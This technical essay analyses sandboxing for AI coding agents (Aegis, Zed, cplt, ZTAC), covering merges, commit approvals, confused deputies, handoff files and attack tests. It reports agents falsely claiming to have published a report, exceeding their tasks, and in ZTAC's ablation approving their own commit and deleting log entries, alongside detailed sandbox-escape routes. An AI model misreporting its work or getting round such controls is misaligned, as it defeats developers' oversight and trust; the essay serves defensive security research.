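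These rules limit what the agent can do with the user's secret. They might not have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, because the request contained the attacker's own key and needed no placeholder.

Aegis allows a web request without a prompt if the user has written a rule permitting it, which in effect approves the request in advance. These requests are an exception to Zhao's description of actions in the sandbox as free of side effects and reversible.

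### Merging three versions of a file

When the agent has finished, it asks Aegis to commit its changes. Copying its files over the originals could destroy work that the developer or another agent did in the meantime. Aegis avoids this with a three-way merge, which compares the baseline, the current real file and the agent's copy.

Suppose two agents start from the same file of prices. Agent A raises the tax and commits first. Agent B, still working from the old version, raises the fee and then tries to commit.

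| Baseline | Real file after A's commit | B's copy | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tax = 20` | `tax = 25` | `tax = 20` | `tax = 25` |
| `discount = 0` | `discount = 0` | `discount = 0` | `discount = 0` |
| `fee = 5` | `fee = 5` | `fee = 8` | `fee = 8` |

Comparing only the real file with B's copy would show that their tax values differ, but not which is newer. The baseline shows that A changed the tax and B didn't, so the merge keeps A's value. Likewise, it keeps B's fee. Real edits also add and remove lines, so Aegis first aligns the versions using the longest sequence of lines they have in common.

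If both agents had changed the fee to different values, Aegis would reject B's whole commit and report the conflicting line. It checks every file before writing any, so a conflict in one file doesn't leave the project half updated. In ten trials with conflicting edits to the same line, it found every conflict.

Changes can also conflict when they are on different lines. In another test, one agent renamed a function while a second added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The lines merged cleanly, but the program no longer compiled. Before the commit, Aegis can bring the other agent's changes into the copy and run a check there, such as a compiler or a test suite. The check caught the problem in all ten trials.

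The check protects against accidents better than against an attacker. The agent may supply the command that the check runs, and it can edit the tests. A malicious change can also compile and pass every test.

### Why the commit is the dangerous moment

A harmful build script can do little in the copy, because it runs inside the sandbox. Merging the script into the real project turns it into a handoff file, which runs with the developer's full authority the next time they build the project in an ordinary terminal.

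Aegis therefore has a list of files that need explicit approval at the commit:

- git's hooks and configuration;
- files that set up the shell when a developer enters a directory;
- instructions for automated build and test services;
- build scripts and package definitions, including npm's `package.json`;
- editor files that define tasks to run.

The list matters most when the user has granted a lease, an approval that covers further commits for a set time, such as an hour. Under a lease, ordinary changes reach the real files without another prompt, but a change to a listed file still prompts the user. Claude Code blocks commands from writing to some of the same files. Aegis lets the agent edit them in its copy, so it can do legitimate work on a build script, and the user decides whether the edits reach the real files.

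Once the user approves a listed file, the agent retries the commit. Zhao doesn't describe a check that the file's contents haven't changed since the user saw them. Zero-Trust Agent Cells, covered later, tie an approval to the exact object.

The list can't cover everything that will run. Zhao acknowledges that an attacker could put harmful code in an ordinary source file that the developer later runs outside Aegis, and suggests either reviewing the changes or continuing to run the project inside the sandbox.

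The install script example shows how little information a reviewer may get. When the agent adds the package, `package.json` changes, so Aegis asks for approval. The reviewer sees one new line with the package's name, which is what the task called for. Because the clone leaves out installed packages, the developer will probably install them again in the real project, and the hostile script will then run outside the sandbox. To prevent that, the reviewer has to judge whether the package is trustworthy, which the list of changes doesn't show.

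Some evidence suggests that people give larger decisions more attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they have spotted an attack.

Large commits are also hard to review. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 55% said that large or multi-file changes by agents were difficult to review, 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reviewing line by line couldn't keep up. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people end up approving agents' code without properly checking it, so a separate agent should review it and call in a person only for doubtful or risky changes. The paper doesn't measure this, and a reviewing agent can be deceived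 too. Still, the concern applies to Aegis, which replaces many small decisions with a few that each take much longer to make properly.

The reviewer also has to decide whether the changes belong to the task. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do, which neither a sandbox nor a merge can detect.

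### How many prompts remain

Zhao estimated the number of prompts from the logs of 52 real coding sessions, which contained 28,087 tool calls. A script counted the prompts that each approval scheme would have produced.

| When the user gets a prompt | Prompts | Share of calls | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every change | 14,974 | 53.31% | 288 |
| Unless the edit is in the project or the command is on an allowlist | 8,016 | 28.54% | 154 |
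| At every commit | 1,397 | 4.97% | 27 |
| Aegis with leases | 315 | 1.12% | 6 |

The allowlist in the second row approves commands by their opening words, such as `git status`. It helps less than one might expect because 39% of the shell commands in the logs combined several commands or contained a short program, and the opening words don't show what the rest of such a command does.

The most favorable figure, 1.12%, depends on leases, during which most changes reach the real files without anyone looking at them. This gives up much of the protection that approval at the commit was meant to provide. The 4.97% figure is a better measure of Zhao's central idea, and it still means less than a tenth as many prompts as per-action approval. A user worried about attacks should probably accept the extra prompts.

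All 52 sessions came from one organization, and the developers in them weren't responding to Aegis's prompts. An agent might also work differently if it had to commit its changes. Zhao used Aegis to develop Aegis in five further sessions, where the rate was 1.72%. None of these figures measures whether users made better decisions.

### Eighty attacks on the author's own system

Zhao also ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories. They included writing outside the project, reading credentials, sending secrets out, misusing a secret on a permitted host, committing files that run automatically, and overwriting another agent's work. All 80 succeeded against an agent with no sandbox, and none succeeded against Aegis on macOS or Linux.

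The 100% figure is not very informative, because Zhao designed every attack to work against an unprotected process and says so. The result for Aegis is more informative, but Zhao designed both the defences and the attacks, and nobody tried to adapt an attack after it failed. Zhao concludes only that each mechanism works as specified, and doesn't claim to rule out other ways around them.

Aegis counted as successful on the ten attempts to commit files that run automatically because it referred all ten to a human, but no human took part in the test. If a user had approved one, the file would have reached the real project.

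Zhao then switched off one component at a time and repeated the attacks. Each time, attacks of the kind that component was meant to stop got through. Without the guard on listed files, for example, all ten harmful files went through under a lease. No component was therefore redundant in these tests, but this too is partly a result of the test design, since Zhao wrote each category of attack with a particular component in mind.

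Zhao tested a sandbox built to resemble those in Claude Code and Codex, rather than the products themselves. It let through 68 of the 80 attacks with network access and 48 without it. Several of the attack categories cover things that a command sandbox isn't meant to handle, such as merging the work of several agents.

An early version of the Linux tests gave a false pass. A mistake in the order of setup steps had hidden the agent's whole workspace, so the attacks on outside files and credentials failed because the sandbox was set up incorrectly. Zhao found, fixed and reported the error. The code and tests are public, so others can look for similar mistakes and add attacks that Zhao didn't think of.

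## Programs already running as the same user

A sandbox around an agent's command doesn't restrict programs that were already running. These include the developer's editor, terminal sessions and credential agent, which is a background program (not an AI agent) that holds login keys in memory and signs with them. These same-user processes run outside the sandbox under the developer's account, so they can do whatever the developer can. A container service, which starts and manages containers, may have even more power, because it often runs with administrator rights but takes requests from the developer's account.

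An agent can use such programs to get around its sandbox by three routes:

- It sends a request to a running program through a local socket or a message bus, and nothing checks the request against the sandbox's rules.
- It leaves a handoff file, and nothing checks the file before a program outside the sandbox executes or obeys it.
- It acts on the other process directly, by sending it a signal or attaching to it as a debugger. On many systems, the kernel allows this between processes of the same account.

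### Why a sandbox can't be added later

The system call that applies Landlock rules takes a set of rules and some flags, but has no argument for naming another process. The rules apply to the thread that makes the call and any children it creates afterwards. By default, as Salaün points out, they don't apply to other threads in the same process. Version 8 of Landlock's interface added a flag that applies the rules to all of the calling process's threads, but not to other processes.

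Likewise, a process installs a seccomp filter for its own system calls, and its children inherit the filter. An ordinary process must first give up the ability to gain privileges from programs it starts. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this keeps a filter from applying to a child with more privileges than the process that installed it. Salaün is similarly concerned that a privileged program could behave unsafely under Landlock restrictions it wasn't written to expect. Imposing rules on a running editor would raise the same problem, because the editor might be halfway through saving a file when the kernel began blocking its system calls.

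Restrictions applied to a running program would also not cover the files and connections it already has open. Landlock's file rules don't apply to files opened before the rules took effect, and its limits on abstract sockets don't stop a process from sending over a connection it has already made. The practical way to restrict a running editor is to close it and start it again inside a sandbox.

Inheritance can also help an attacker. If a sandboxed install script requests a program from a container service, the program descends from the service and inherits the service's limits, if it has any. The kernel still restricts every descendant of the sandboxed command, but that doesn't cover a program started by the service.

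### Requests through local sockets

Suppose the sandbox stops the install script from reading the developer's private key but lets it connect to the credential agent's socket. The script can still have the credential agent sign a login request with the key. With access to a container service, the script might also be able to start a container that can read the developer's home directory and use the network freely, because the sandbox's file rules and proxy wouldn't apply to it.

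A message bus passes requests among many programs, so access to its one socket may give the script access to all of them. File permissions don't stop the script from connecting, because it runs under the developer's account and the socket accepts connections from that account. Making the surrounding directory read-only doesn't stop it either, because connecting to a socket doesn't modify the directory.

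On Linux, a sandbox can leave the socket's file out of the command's mount namespace, so the command has no path to it. Abstract sockets have no file, but running the command in a new network namespace keeps it from reaching those outside. A seccomp filter can block the creation of all Unix sockets, as the optional filter in Claude Code does, but it can't allow one socket and block another because it can't read the socket's path.

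*[PATCH 1/6] landlock*, a proposed kernel change, noted that Landlock's file rules didn't control access to sockets with a path, even though these sockets appear in the filesystem. Restrictions on abstract sockets came earlier, and Phoronix's *Landlock Sandboxing Now Supports More Controls Around Unix Sockets* reported them for Linux 6.12. In April 2026, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted a control for sockets with a path for Linux 7.1. Salaün's documentation from June 2026 lists it under version 9 of the interface.

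| Action against a program outside the sandbox | First Landlock version that can block it | Can a rule allow exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging it | 1, automatically | No |
| Connecting to its TCP port | 4 | Yes, by port number |
| Sending it a signal | 6 | No |
| Connecting to its abstract socket | 6 | No |
| Connecting to its socket with a path | 9 | Yes, by path |
| Sending data to its UDP port | 10 | Yes, by port number |

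Current versions of Landlock can block connections to Unix sockets that have a filesystem path, but only if the kernel is recent enough and the program that sets up the sandbox requests the restriction. Linux 6.12, the minimum for Sandlock, is too old. Landlock is designed so that a kernel update never makes an existing sandbox stricter, because that could break applications. Updating Linux therefore doesn't close the gap in a sandbox written for an older version of Landlock.

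The new control is fairly convenient. A rule can allow a test database's socket while blocking the credential agent's. Because the control covers only servers created outside the sandbox, a test suite can still start its own server and connect to it.

Services on local network ports are harder to separate. Landlock's rules can't specify a server's address, so a rule that allows connections to a remote database also allows connections to a local one on the same port. A network namespace or a broker that checks addresses can distinguish the two.

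On macOS, programs also reach system services by name through a messaging system called Mach. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, describes an allowlist of the Mach services that developer tools need. The list leaves out services that could launch programs outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record audio. An agent may need some of these services itself. navikt's *cplt*, which sandboxes GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and others, allows access to the macOS Keychain, where the system stores passwords, because Copilot keeps its login token there.

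### The confused deputy

When the container service opens a file for the install script, the kernel checks the service's permissions. The service is allowed to open the file, so the access succeeds, and a log of file accesses would show the service doing its normal work. The service is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority by acting on a request from someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from the title of a 1988 article by Norm Hardy.

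Linux can give a service the account that opened a socket connection, but this doesn't distinguish a sandboxed script from the developer's own tools, because they use the same account. The service would need to identify which sandbox the request came from and what that sandbox allows. Most local services were written before anyone ran agents this way, and they treat a request from any program under the user's account as if the user had made it.

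One remedy is for the requester to supply the authority along with the request. For example, a program can pass a service an open file descriptor instead of a file name. The service then works on a file the requester was able to open, and doesn't use its own permission to open anything. The service must be designed to accept descriptors, so a sandbox can't add this protection from outside.

The broker can become a confused deputy too, because its job is to use authority that the agent lacks. Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects* that any process running as the same user can connect to the broker's socket, and therefore requires a signature on each request. Zed avoids creating another confused deputy when it sets up its Linux sandbox. It refuses to use a version of bubblewrap that runs with administrator rights, because the model can influence some of bubblewrap's arguments.

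### Why a copy-on-write layer doesn't help with requests

Suppose the agent is working in an AgentFS overlay and has edited `app.py`. It then asks the developer's editor, which is running outside the overlay, to reformat `app.py`. That name refers to the agent's edited copy only inside the overlay, so the editor reformats the original file. The change doesn't appear in the list of differences, and discarding the agent's work doesn't undo it.

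A clone like the one in Aegis has the same weakness if the agent can name the original project in a request to a service. The service opens the original with its own permissions, even though the agent's own commands can't write there. Likewise, a container service that receives the real project's path gives its container the real files.

Copy-on-write is more useful against handoff files, which the developer's editor doesn't find until the commit.

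### Files that a trusted program later obeys

In a handoff, the agent writes files in the project, and the developer's tools later read and run them. Both actions are permitted. If the kernel checks each access separately, it allows both, even though together they let the agent's code run with the developer's authority. Days can pass between the two actions, and Commey observes that an agent's writes outlive its session, so the sandbox may no longer exist when the file takes effect.

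Protecting known file names stops some of these handoffs, but the program that acts on a file may not identify it by the name in the rule. For example, git recognizes a repository by the files it contains, whatever the directory's name. Editors find Python virtual environments, which are directories with their own copy of Python and its packages, in a similar way. On a case-insensitive filesystem, a rule may also miss a protected name written with different capitalization.

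Commey therefore writes rules for the file that makes a directory dangerous rather than for the directory's usual name, so the rules still work if an attacker renames the directory. But each program that follows instructions in files needs its own rule, and a new editor extension can add another such program. No rule can cover the build scripts and tests that the agent is supposed to edit, so Commey leaves them to a review of the changes.

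Review works best when the program outside the sandbox runs only after the developer starts it. A build script usually does nothing until somebody starts a build, so the developer has a chance to read it first. But an editor may look for Python environments on its own, and some shell prompts run git every time they appear. A changed file that affects one of these programs could cause code to run before the developer has seen the list of changes. The sandbox has to block writes to such files or hold them in a private layer.

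According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security disclosed gaps of this kind in 2026, reporting seven findings across Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Some involved project files that trusted programs later acted on, and others involved privileged local services. Commey notes that most of the escapes didn't break the sandbox itself.

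The vendors disagreed about how serious the findings were. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, while Google rated the two findings in Antigravity as hard to exploit and hadn't fixed them at the time of the July report. The attacks require a developer to trust a malicious repository, which limits them. Pillar replied that developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time. That seems right to me, and the point of a sandbox is to make doing so reasonably safe.

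### Signals and debugging

A signal can stop or interrupt another program, and a debugger can read and change its memory. An attacker who could debug the developer's editor would control a process with all of the developer's authority.

Current mechanisms close this route better than the other two. Landlock lets a sandboxed process debug only processes in its own sandbox or in one nested inside it. This restriction needs no rule and also covers the special files through which Linux exposes another process's memory. Since version 6, Landlock can also block signals if the program that sets up the sandbox requests it. A separate process namespace is another option, since a command can't signal or debug a process it can't see. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can deny signals to other processes, as Commey's does.

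A seccomp filter can hand a system call to a debugger, which may change the call, and the kernel doesn't run the filter again. The Linux kernel documentation therefore warns sandbox designers not to allow debugging without extreme care, even between two sandboxed processes.

A sandboxed command may also be able to control outside programs directly if it shares a terminal with them, as terminals have traditionally allowed this. Modern Linux systems require an administrator's capability for it, although that requirement is configurable for one of the operations. Landlock's restrictions on device operations don't cover a terminal that was already open when the command inherited it. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing the inherited terminal or reopening it after the restrictions take effect.

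### What Zed's sandbox leaves out

Zed's documentation is unusually explicit about the programs its sandbox doesn't cover. The sandbox applies to two tools of the built-in agent, the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages. It doesn't cover:

- Zed itself;
- language servers, which analyze code and report errors as the developer types;
- extensions;
- tasks, which are commands the developer has set up in the editor;
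- ordinary terminal tabs;
- the built-in git client;
- external agents, and what Zed calls terminal threads.

Zed blocks Unix sockets so that sandboxed commands can't send requests to programs already running as the same user. Its examples of what a command could otherwise misuse are the desktop's message bus and container services. Zed also makes git's own files in the project read-only. The user can't lift that protection while a command is in the sandbox, even by approving writes to the whole disk.

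Programs outside the sandbox can still run code from files the agent writes. Zed warns that an agent could add code to the project that a language server runs automatically, or change a build script that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal. An agent could also create a nested repository and control its git settings, because the protection covers only the existing repository's files. Zed suggests turning off language servers that execute project code, using a shell prompt that doesn't run programs chosen by a repository, and reading changes before committing them.

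These are sensible precautions, but they require the developer to know which tools execute project files. Turning off part of a language server also removes some of the error checking that makes the editor useful.

### Hiding sockets

Blocking every local socket is the simplest defence against requests to running programs, but it also breaks features that depend on those sockets. By default, navikt's cplt blocks the SSH agent and all outgoing connections to local ports. It also turns off git commit signing, because the sandboxed command can't reach the private keys.

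Developers can restore some of these functions. One option allows signing by opening the socket of GPG, a program that signs with the developer's keys, but keeps the private key files closed. This prevents theft of the key, but the sandboxed command can presumably still request signatures on git commits the developer hasn't seen. Other options open a named socket or a single local port. Some web development tools communicate with their own processes over random ports, so they need access to all local ports, which also exposes every other service listening on one.

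The setting for Docker access appears only in cplt's most permissive preset, which navikt marks as dangerous. The warning seems fair, because a container service can do far more than the task is likely to need. If an agent has to use containers, a broker that accepts only a few specific requests would be safer than direct access to the service's socket.

### Protecting configuration files

NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance treats three controls as mandatory: limiting outgoing network connections, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The two write controls deal largely with handoff files. With write access outside the project, an attacker could alter a file that the shell runs at startup, change a setting so that a tool sends data to the wrong server, or leave a fake copy of a common program where the developer's tools will find it.

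Some files inside the project, such as hooks and tool server settings, are dangerous because their commands often run outside the sandbox, as in Claude Code. NVIDIA warns that a harmful hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. It also says organizations should block writes to known sensitive paths even when the user approves them.

The restriction interferes with some legitimate work, such as git commits, as it does in Codex. In Zed, the agent has to leave a commit to the developer or ask to run the command without the sandbox. Running it without the sandbox gives the command far more authority than a commit needs. Tools also differ in what they protect. For example, cplt blocks writes to git's hooks and configuration but allows changes to an editor's task files, which navikt lists as a known risk.

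NVIDIA's three mandatory controls don't explicitly cover requests to local services, so a sandbox could meet all three and still leave a container service's socket open. Its recommended controls go further and include a separate account, a sandbox around the whole editor, and virtualization.

### A separate user account

If the agent runs under its own account, ordinary permissions stop it from signalling or debugging the developer's processes, accessing private files in the developer's home directory, or connecting to sockets that accept only the developer's account. This works on older kernels too, and doesn't require the sandbox designer to anticipate every service.

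But some services accept requests from any account. A development database that listens on a local port without a password can't identify the account behind a connection without an extra check. An administrator might also have given the agent's account access to the container service so the agent can run tests, which would undo much of the separation.

Handoff files still work because the two accounts have to share the project. The agent writes a file under its own account, and the developer's editor runs it under the developer's account.

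### A sandbox around the whole editor

NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor, along with the hooks, tool servers and other programs it starts. The language servers, tasks and terminals in Zed's list would then run under the same limits as the agent's commands. If one of them executed a handoff file, that file could do only what the editor's sandbox allowed.

The editor's sandbox also has to permit what the developer needs the editor to do, such as pushing code, debugging a program or opening a second project. The agent gets that access too unless it has a stricter sandbox of its own inside the editor's. It is better to use both, with narrow limits on each command and wider ones on the editor. Landlock supports this directly by letting rules be layered.

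The outer sandbox also doesn't cover programs started outside the editor. The build script regains full authority if the developer runs it from a separate terminal program, or if a background program that watches the project for changes runs it. To get the full benefit, the developer has to open, build and test the project inside the sandbox every time.

### A virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel and running services, so the agent can't reach the host's credential agent or message bus unless somebody connects them. This protects against flaws in a shared kernel and removes most of the programs that the agent could use as confused deputies, so the developer no longer has to find and block each one.

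A virtual machine uses memory, takes time to start and requires the developer to set up development tools a second time. NVIDIA also recommends managing the sandbox's lifetime, because code and secrets can accumulate in an environment that nobody clears out. A virtual machine that a developer keeps for months may end up with its own stored passwords and privileged services, which the agent could reach.

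Convenience features can bring back the original problem. If the developer forwards the host's credential agent into the virtual machine, the install script can request signatures from it. If the virtual machine shares the project folder with the host, an editor on the host will read the agent's files as soon as they appear.

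## Zero-Trust Agent Cells: a broker as the only way out

Claude Code, Codex and Sandlock sandbox the agent's commands but trust the agent program that starts them. Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a macOS prototype that Commey described in October 2026, sandboxes the agent program too. The agent can do little except send requests to a broker through a single socket. The broker either refuses a request or carries it out for the agent by reading or writing files, running programs or making web requests.

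ZTAC's threat model assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the agent program and any code the agent runs. The attacker knows the policy and may have planted misleading files in the project before the session began. The design still has to trust the kernel, the broker, the person who writes the policy and the person who answers approval requests.

### Confining the whole agent

A cell consists of one agent process, its project directory, a signing key and a list of tools that it may ask the broker to use. A Seatbelt profile lets the process load its own libraries, read its key and connect to the broker's socket. The process can't open network connections, start other programs or send them signals. Because the broker's socket is the only one it can connect to, it can't send requests to the developer's credential agent or container service.

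The agent has to go through the broker even to read its own project files. Commey concedes that direct reads would be faster, but the policy has to check reads of sensitive files, which it can do only if they pass through the broker. The profile still leaves a small gap, because it lets the agent check whether any file on the computer exists and how large it is.

The agent also needs the broker to reach its language model, so the egress allowlist of any working cell includes the model provider's service. This matters for the leaks described below.

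### A name and the object behind it

Suppose a project contains `latest.txt`, a symbolic link to `reports/march.txt`. The agent asks to read `latest.txt`, and the developer, who knows that the March report is public, agrees. Before the agent opens the file, a monthly script points the link at the April report, which is still confidential. The agent opens `latest.txt` and gets the April report.

Nobody in this example meant any harm. The developer approved a name, but the agent read whatever object the name led to at the time of use. An attacker who controls an agent can bring about such a mismatch on purpose, because the agent can create files and links itself. Commey finds the same gap in five places:

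| What the check looks at | What determines the effect |
|---|---|
| A file's path | The file that the path leads to when a program opens it |
| A command's text | Everything that the command's options make it do |
| A repository's directory | The configuration that git finds there |
| A file's place in the project | The outside program that later runs or obeys the file |
| An approved request | The files and changes it refers to when it runs |

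The first row covers check-to-use races, an old problem that J2 could not fully prevent. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a version of it in an agent's own steps, when the agent checks a file or a service's reply and then acts after it has changed. They built a benchmark of 66 tasks to measure this. Their three countermeasures together reduced the vulnerabilities from 12% to 8%. Commey's broker instead finds the object first, decides about that object, and confirms at the moment of use that it has reached the same one.

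### One file read in six stages

Take the same request for `latest.txt`, in a project whose policy requires approval to read anything in `reports`.

The request carries the time, a random number and a signature made with the cell's key. The broker first checks the signature and whether this cell may use the file-reading tool. It rejects requests more than 30 seconds old and any whose random number it has already received, so nobody can capture a request and send it again. It saves the random number to disk before continuing, so this protection survives a restart.

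It then follows the link to `reports/march.txt` and confirms that this file is inside the project. It also records the file's inode number, which identifies the file on its disk regardless of its name. Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork to follow links before checking a path, because checking first could let a link in a permitted folder lead outside that folder.

Hard links need different treatment. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so the broker has no redirection to follow. If a file has more than one name, the broker can't tell which rule the other names would match, so it requires approval before reading the file.

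In the third stage, the broker decides whether to allow the read, ask for approval or refuse. It compares the resolved path with the policy's rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Here, the rule on `reports` requires approval, even though the path the agent requested was outside that directory. If no rule matches, the broker allows the access. The default policy has 26 rules, mostly covering credentials and handoff files, so the agent can read a confidential file with an ordinary name until the user adds a rule for it.

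The fourth stage is the gate, where the broker holds the request and shows the reviewer "read `reports/march.txt`" instead of the name the agent used. It also shows the agent's stated reason, which doesn't affect the broker's decision but could mislead the reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the agent resends the request with the approval's identifier.

To execute the read, the broker first resolves the name again and checks that the approval still matches. Then it opens the project directory and moves down the resolved path one directory at a time, refusing to follow any link. Finally, it compares the inode number of the file it reached with the one it recorded, and reads the file only if they match. If the monthly script has changed the link in the meantime, the agent gets an error instead of the April report.

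The sixth stage, recording, begins before the read. The broker writes an authorization record first and adds the result afterwards. If it can't write the first record, it doesn't perform the operation. The broker signs each record, which includes a hash of the previous one (a short value computed from its contents). Changing or removing a record in the middle therefore breaks the chain. Cutting records off the end leaves a valid but shorter chain, so detecting that requires a recent hash or receipt kept elsewhere.

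In Commey's tests, the broker didn't force each of these records to disk, so a crash could lose the latest ones. An investigator also can't use the log to see exactly what a request contained, because it stores a summary and a hash of the request's details.

A record kept outside the agent is useful even without an attacker. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a broker that refused to publish an agent's status report. In all four such runs, the agent told the user it had published the report, and only the outside records showed that it had not.

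### What an approval covers

An approval in ZTAC allows one execution of one request, by one cell, on the object that the reviewer saw. It expires after ten minutes. A request to write a file includes the new contents, so the agent can't use the approval to write different contents.

A git commit has the same problem as the link in the example, because the command commits whatever changes are staged when it runs. ZTAC ties the approval to the repository's current commit, branch and staged changes. If the agent stages something else after the review, the approval is no longer valid. Commey doesn't claim this protection for merges and rebases, which depend on parts of the repository that the approval isn't tied to.

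Tying an approval to the request alone would be simpler, but it can let unapproved changes through. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this in Claude Code with ordinary tasks and no injected instructions. In one scenario, the settings permitted one exact git commit command, in a project where a hook automatically staged every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the approval wasn't meant to cover. In 18 of 19 runs of another scenario, a helper agent relied on permission that the settings had given to the main agent. This second result depends on Wang's strict policy, since a user might reasonably expect a helper to share the main agent's permissions.

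Wang then designed an approval token that records the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Replaying the recorded runs showed that the token would have stopped every case involving the helper. It made no significant difference to the git commits, because they matched the approved details and differed only in their effect. ZTAC handles those commits by running git with its hooks turned off.

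A reviewer may also not know what effects a command will have. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval requests with what happened when the commands ran. In 40 cases, the request named the command correctly but omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Adding general knowledge about each command reduced this to 17, and information from the project's files reduced it to 13. In a separate test of 17 workflows, predicting effects before approval cut omitted effects from 10 to 3. These predictions cover six broad kinds of effect, so a reviewer might learn that an installation writes files but not which ones.

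### Why the broker's own programs need a sandbox

The broker can check a file read because it does the reading itself, but it can't tell from the command which files a Python script will open once it starts. If scripts could read the whole project, the agent could get around the rule on `reports` with a one-line program.

ZTAC therefore runs every program in a Seatbelt sandbox, using a profile that the broker generates from the same path rules. A script that tries to open the March report gets an error from the kernel, even if it goes through `latest.txt`, because Seatbelt also checks the resolved path. The profile also prevents the program from using the network, connecting to the broker or creating other processes.

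The broker applies the first rule that matches, while Seatbelt applies the last, so ZTAC reverses the order of the rules when translating them. Commey tested both on 52 combinations of path and access, and all gave the specified results, including three where the two are meant to differ.

The profile is stricter than the broker. A running program can't wait for a reviewer, so the profile denies anything that the broker would hold for approval. It also stops programs from renaming protected files or the directories that contain them, because the rule might not cover the new path. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a collection of design decisions for agent programs, recommends the same precaution for any sandbox whose rules describe paths. It also warns that a hard link made earlier still gives access to a protected file. To prevent this, ZTAC refuses to start any program while the project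 contains a file with more than one name. This also blocks some harmless projects, such as repositories that git has cloned from a local directory.

Git gets extra restrictions because it has to write to its own directory, and the sandbox can't distinguish a routine update there from a harmful one. The broker fixes which repository git uses, overrides 14 settings that could start other programs, and rejects options that write files or select another repository. Git also has no network access, so an agent can't push a branch in the usual way.

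These limits would stop all five attempts by the hostile install script, if a rule covers the handoff file. But they would also stop the package manager from working, since it needs the network and usually starts other programs. The agent might download a package through the broker's web tool and unpack it, but any installation step that starts a second program would fail. ZTAC therefore meets the standard set at the beginning, that the package should work after installation, only for simple packages.

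### Seventy-four attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project. Each attack had a goal, such as reading a secret or changing a file outside the project. The test program checked whether the attacker had achieved it, and didn't rely on the broker's reports to do so. Commey replaced real secrets with unique marker strings, which the test program could look for in replies and in the logs of local web services. With scripts instead of a model, an attack couldn't fail merely because the model ignored an injected instruction.

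The experiment compared five designs. The first gave the agent direct access, so it could do anything the user could. The second used an allowlist that checked paths, commands and web hosts by name. The third added a sandbox around commands, which blocked network access and limited writes to the project and a temporary directory. The fourth used ZTAC's broker without the agent's own sandbox, and the fifth was the full system. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and, in brackets, how many the broker held for review.

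| Attacks | Total | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Through programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Through handoff files | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Over the network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| On signed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
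| On approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| All | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The totals exaggerate the difference somewhat. The three simpler designs have no signed requests or approvals, so they automatically fail to stop the 11 attacks in those two categories. Of the other 63 attacks, the allowlist with a command sandbox still failed to stop 45, while ZTAC failed to stop 2.

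In the eight handoff attacks, the agent left a file for a program outside the sandbox. For some attacks, the test program simulated the developer by running git or Python on the planted files without a sandbox. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it only checked that the harmful file was in place. All eight attacks succeeded against each of the simpler designs. ZTAC blocked the three in which a script wrote the file and held the five in which the agent asked the broker to write it.

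The command sandbox in this comparison had no rules about particular files. The file rules in Claude Code and Codex would probably have stopped some of the eight attacks, so the result doesn't show how either product performs.

Ten of the 74 attacks recreated incidents that had been publicly reported, including some of the Pillar Security findings. ZTAC blocked seven and held three, while the allowlist with a command sandbox stopped four. Commey reproduced the mechanisms in a test environment and didn't run the attacks on the affected products.

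An attack held for review can still succeed if the reviewer approves it. No reviewer answered the 14 held requests, so they were counted as contained. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 13 of the 14 succeeded, which suggests what would happen if a reviewer approved everything. Anthropic's figures on how often users approve prompts make that a realistic concern, although ZTAC's prompts show the real target of a request.

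Commey also removed other defences, one or two at a time, to find out which attacks each one stopped:

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Path rules in the sandbox around programs | 7 |
| Resolving names before deciding | 5 |
| Restrictions on git and the sandbox around programs | 5 |
| Signatures on requests | 3 |
| Exact matching of web destinations | 3 |
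| Tying approvals to objects | 2 |
| Link-free opening of files | 0 |
| Ban on creating processes | 0 |
| Link-free opening and the ban on processes | 1 |

The counts depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey wrote, so they don't rank the defences by importance. Tying approvals to objects stopped only two additional attacks, but without it both succeeded even though the request matched its approval exactly.

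The last three rows show two defences against the same race, in which a background process changes a directory while the broker is reading it. Either defence alone stopped the race. In a repeated test, the race succeeded in all ten trials with neither defence active and in none with at least one active.

### Ten attempts to go around the broker

In the ten direct attacks, the agent process bypassed the broker. All ten succeeded when the broker was running but the agent had no sandbox around it. The agent read the private key, opened its own network connections and started a shell. It also approved its own pending git commit by editing the broker's list of approvals, and deleted entries from the log.

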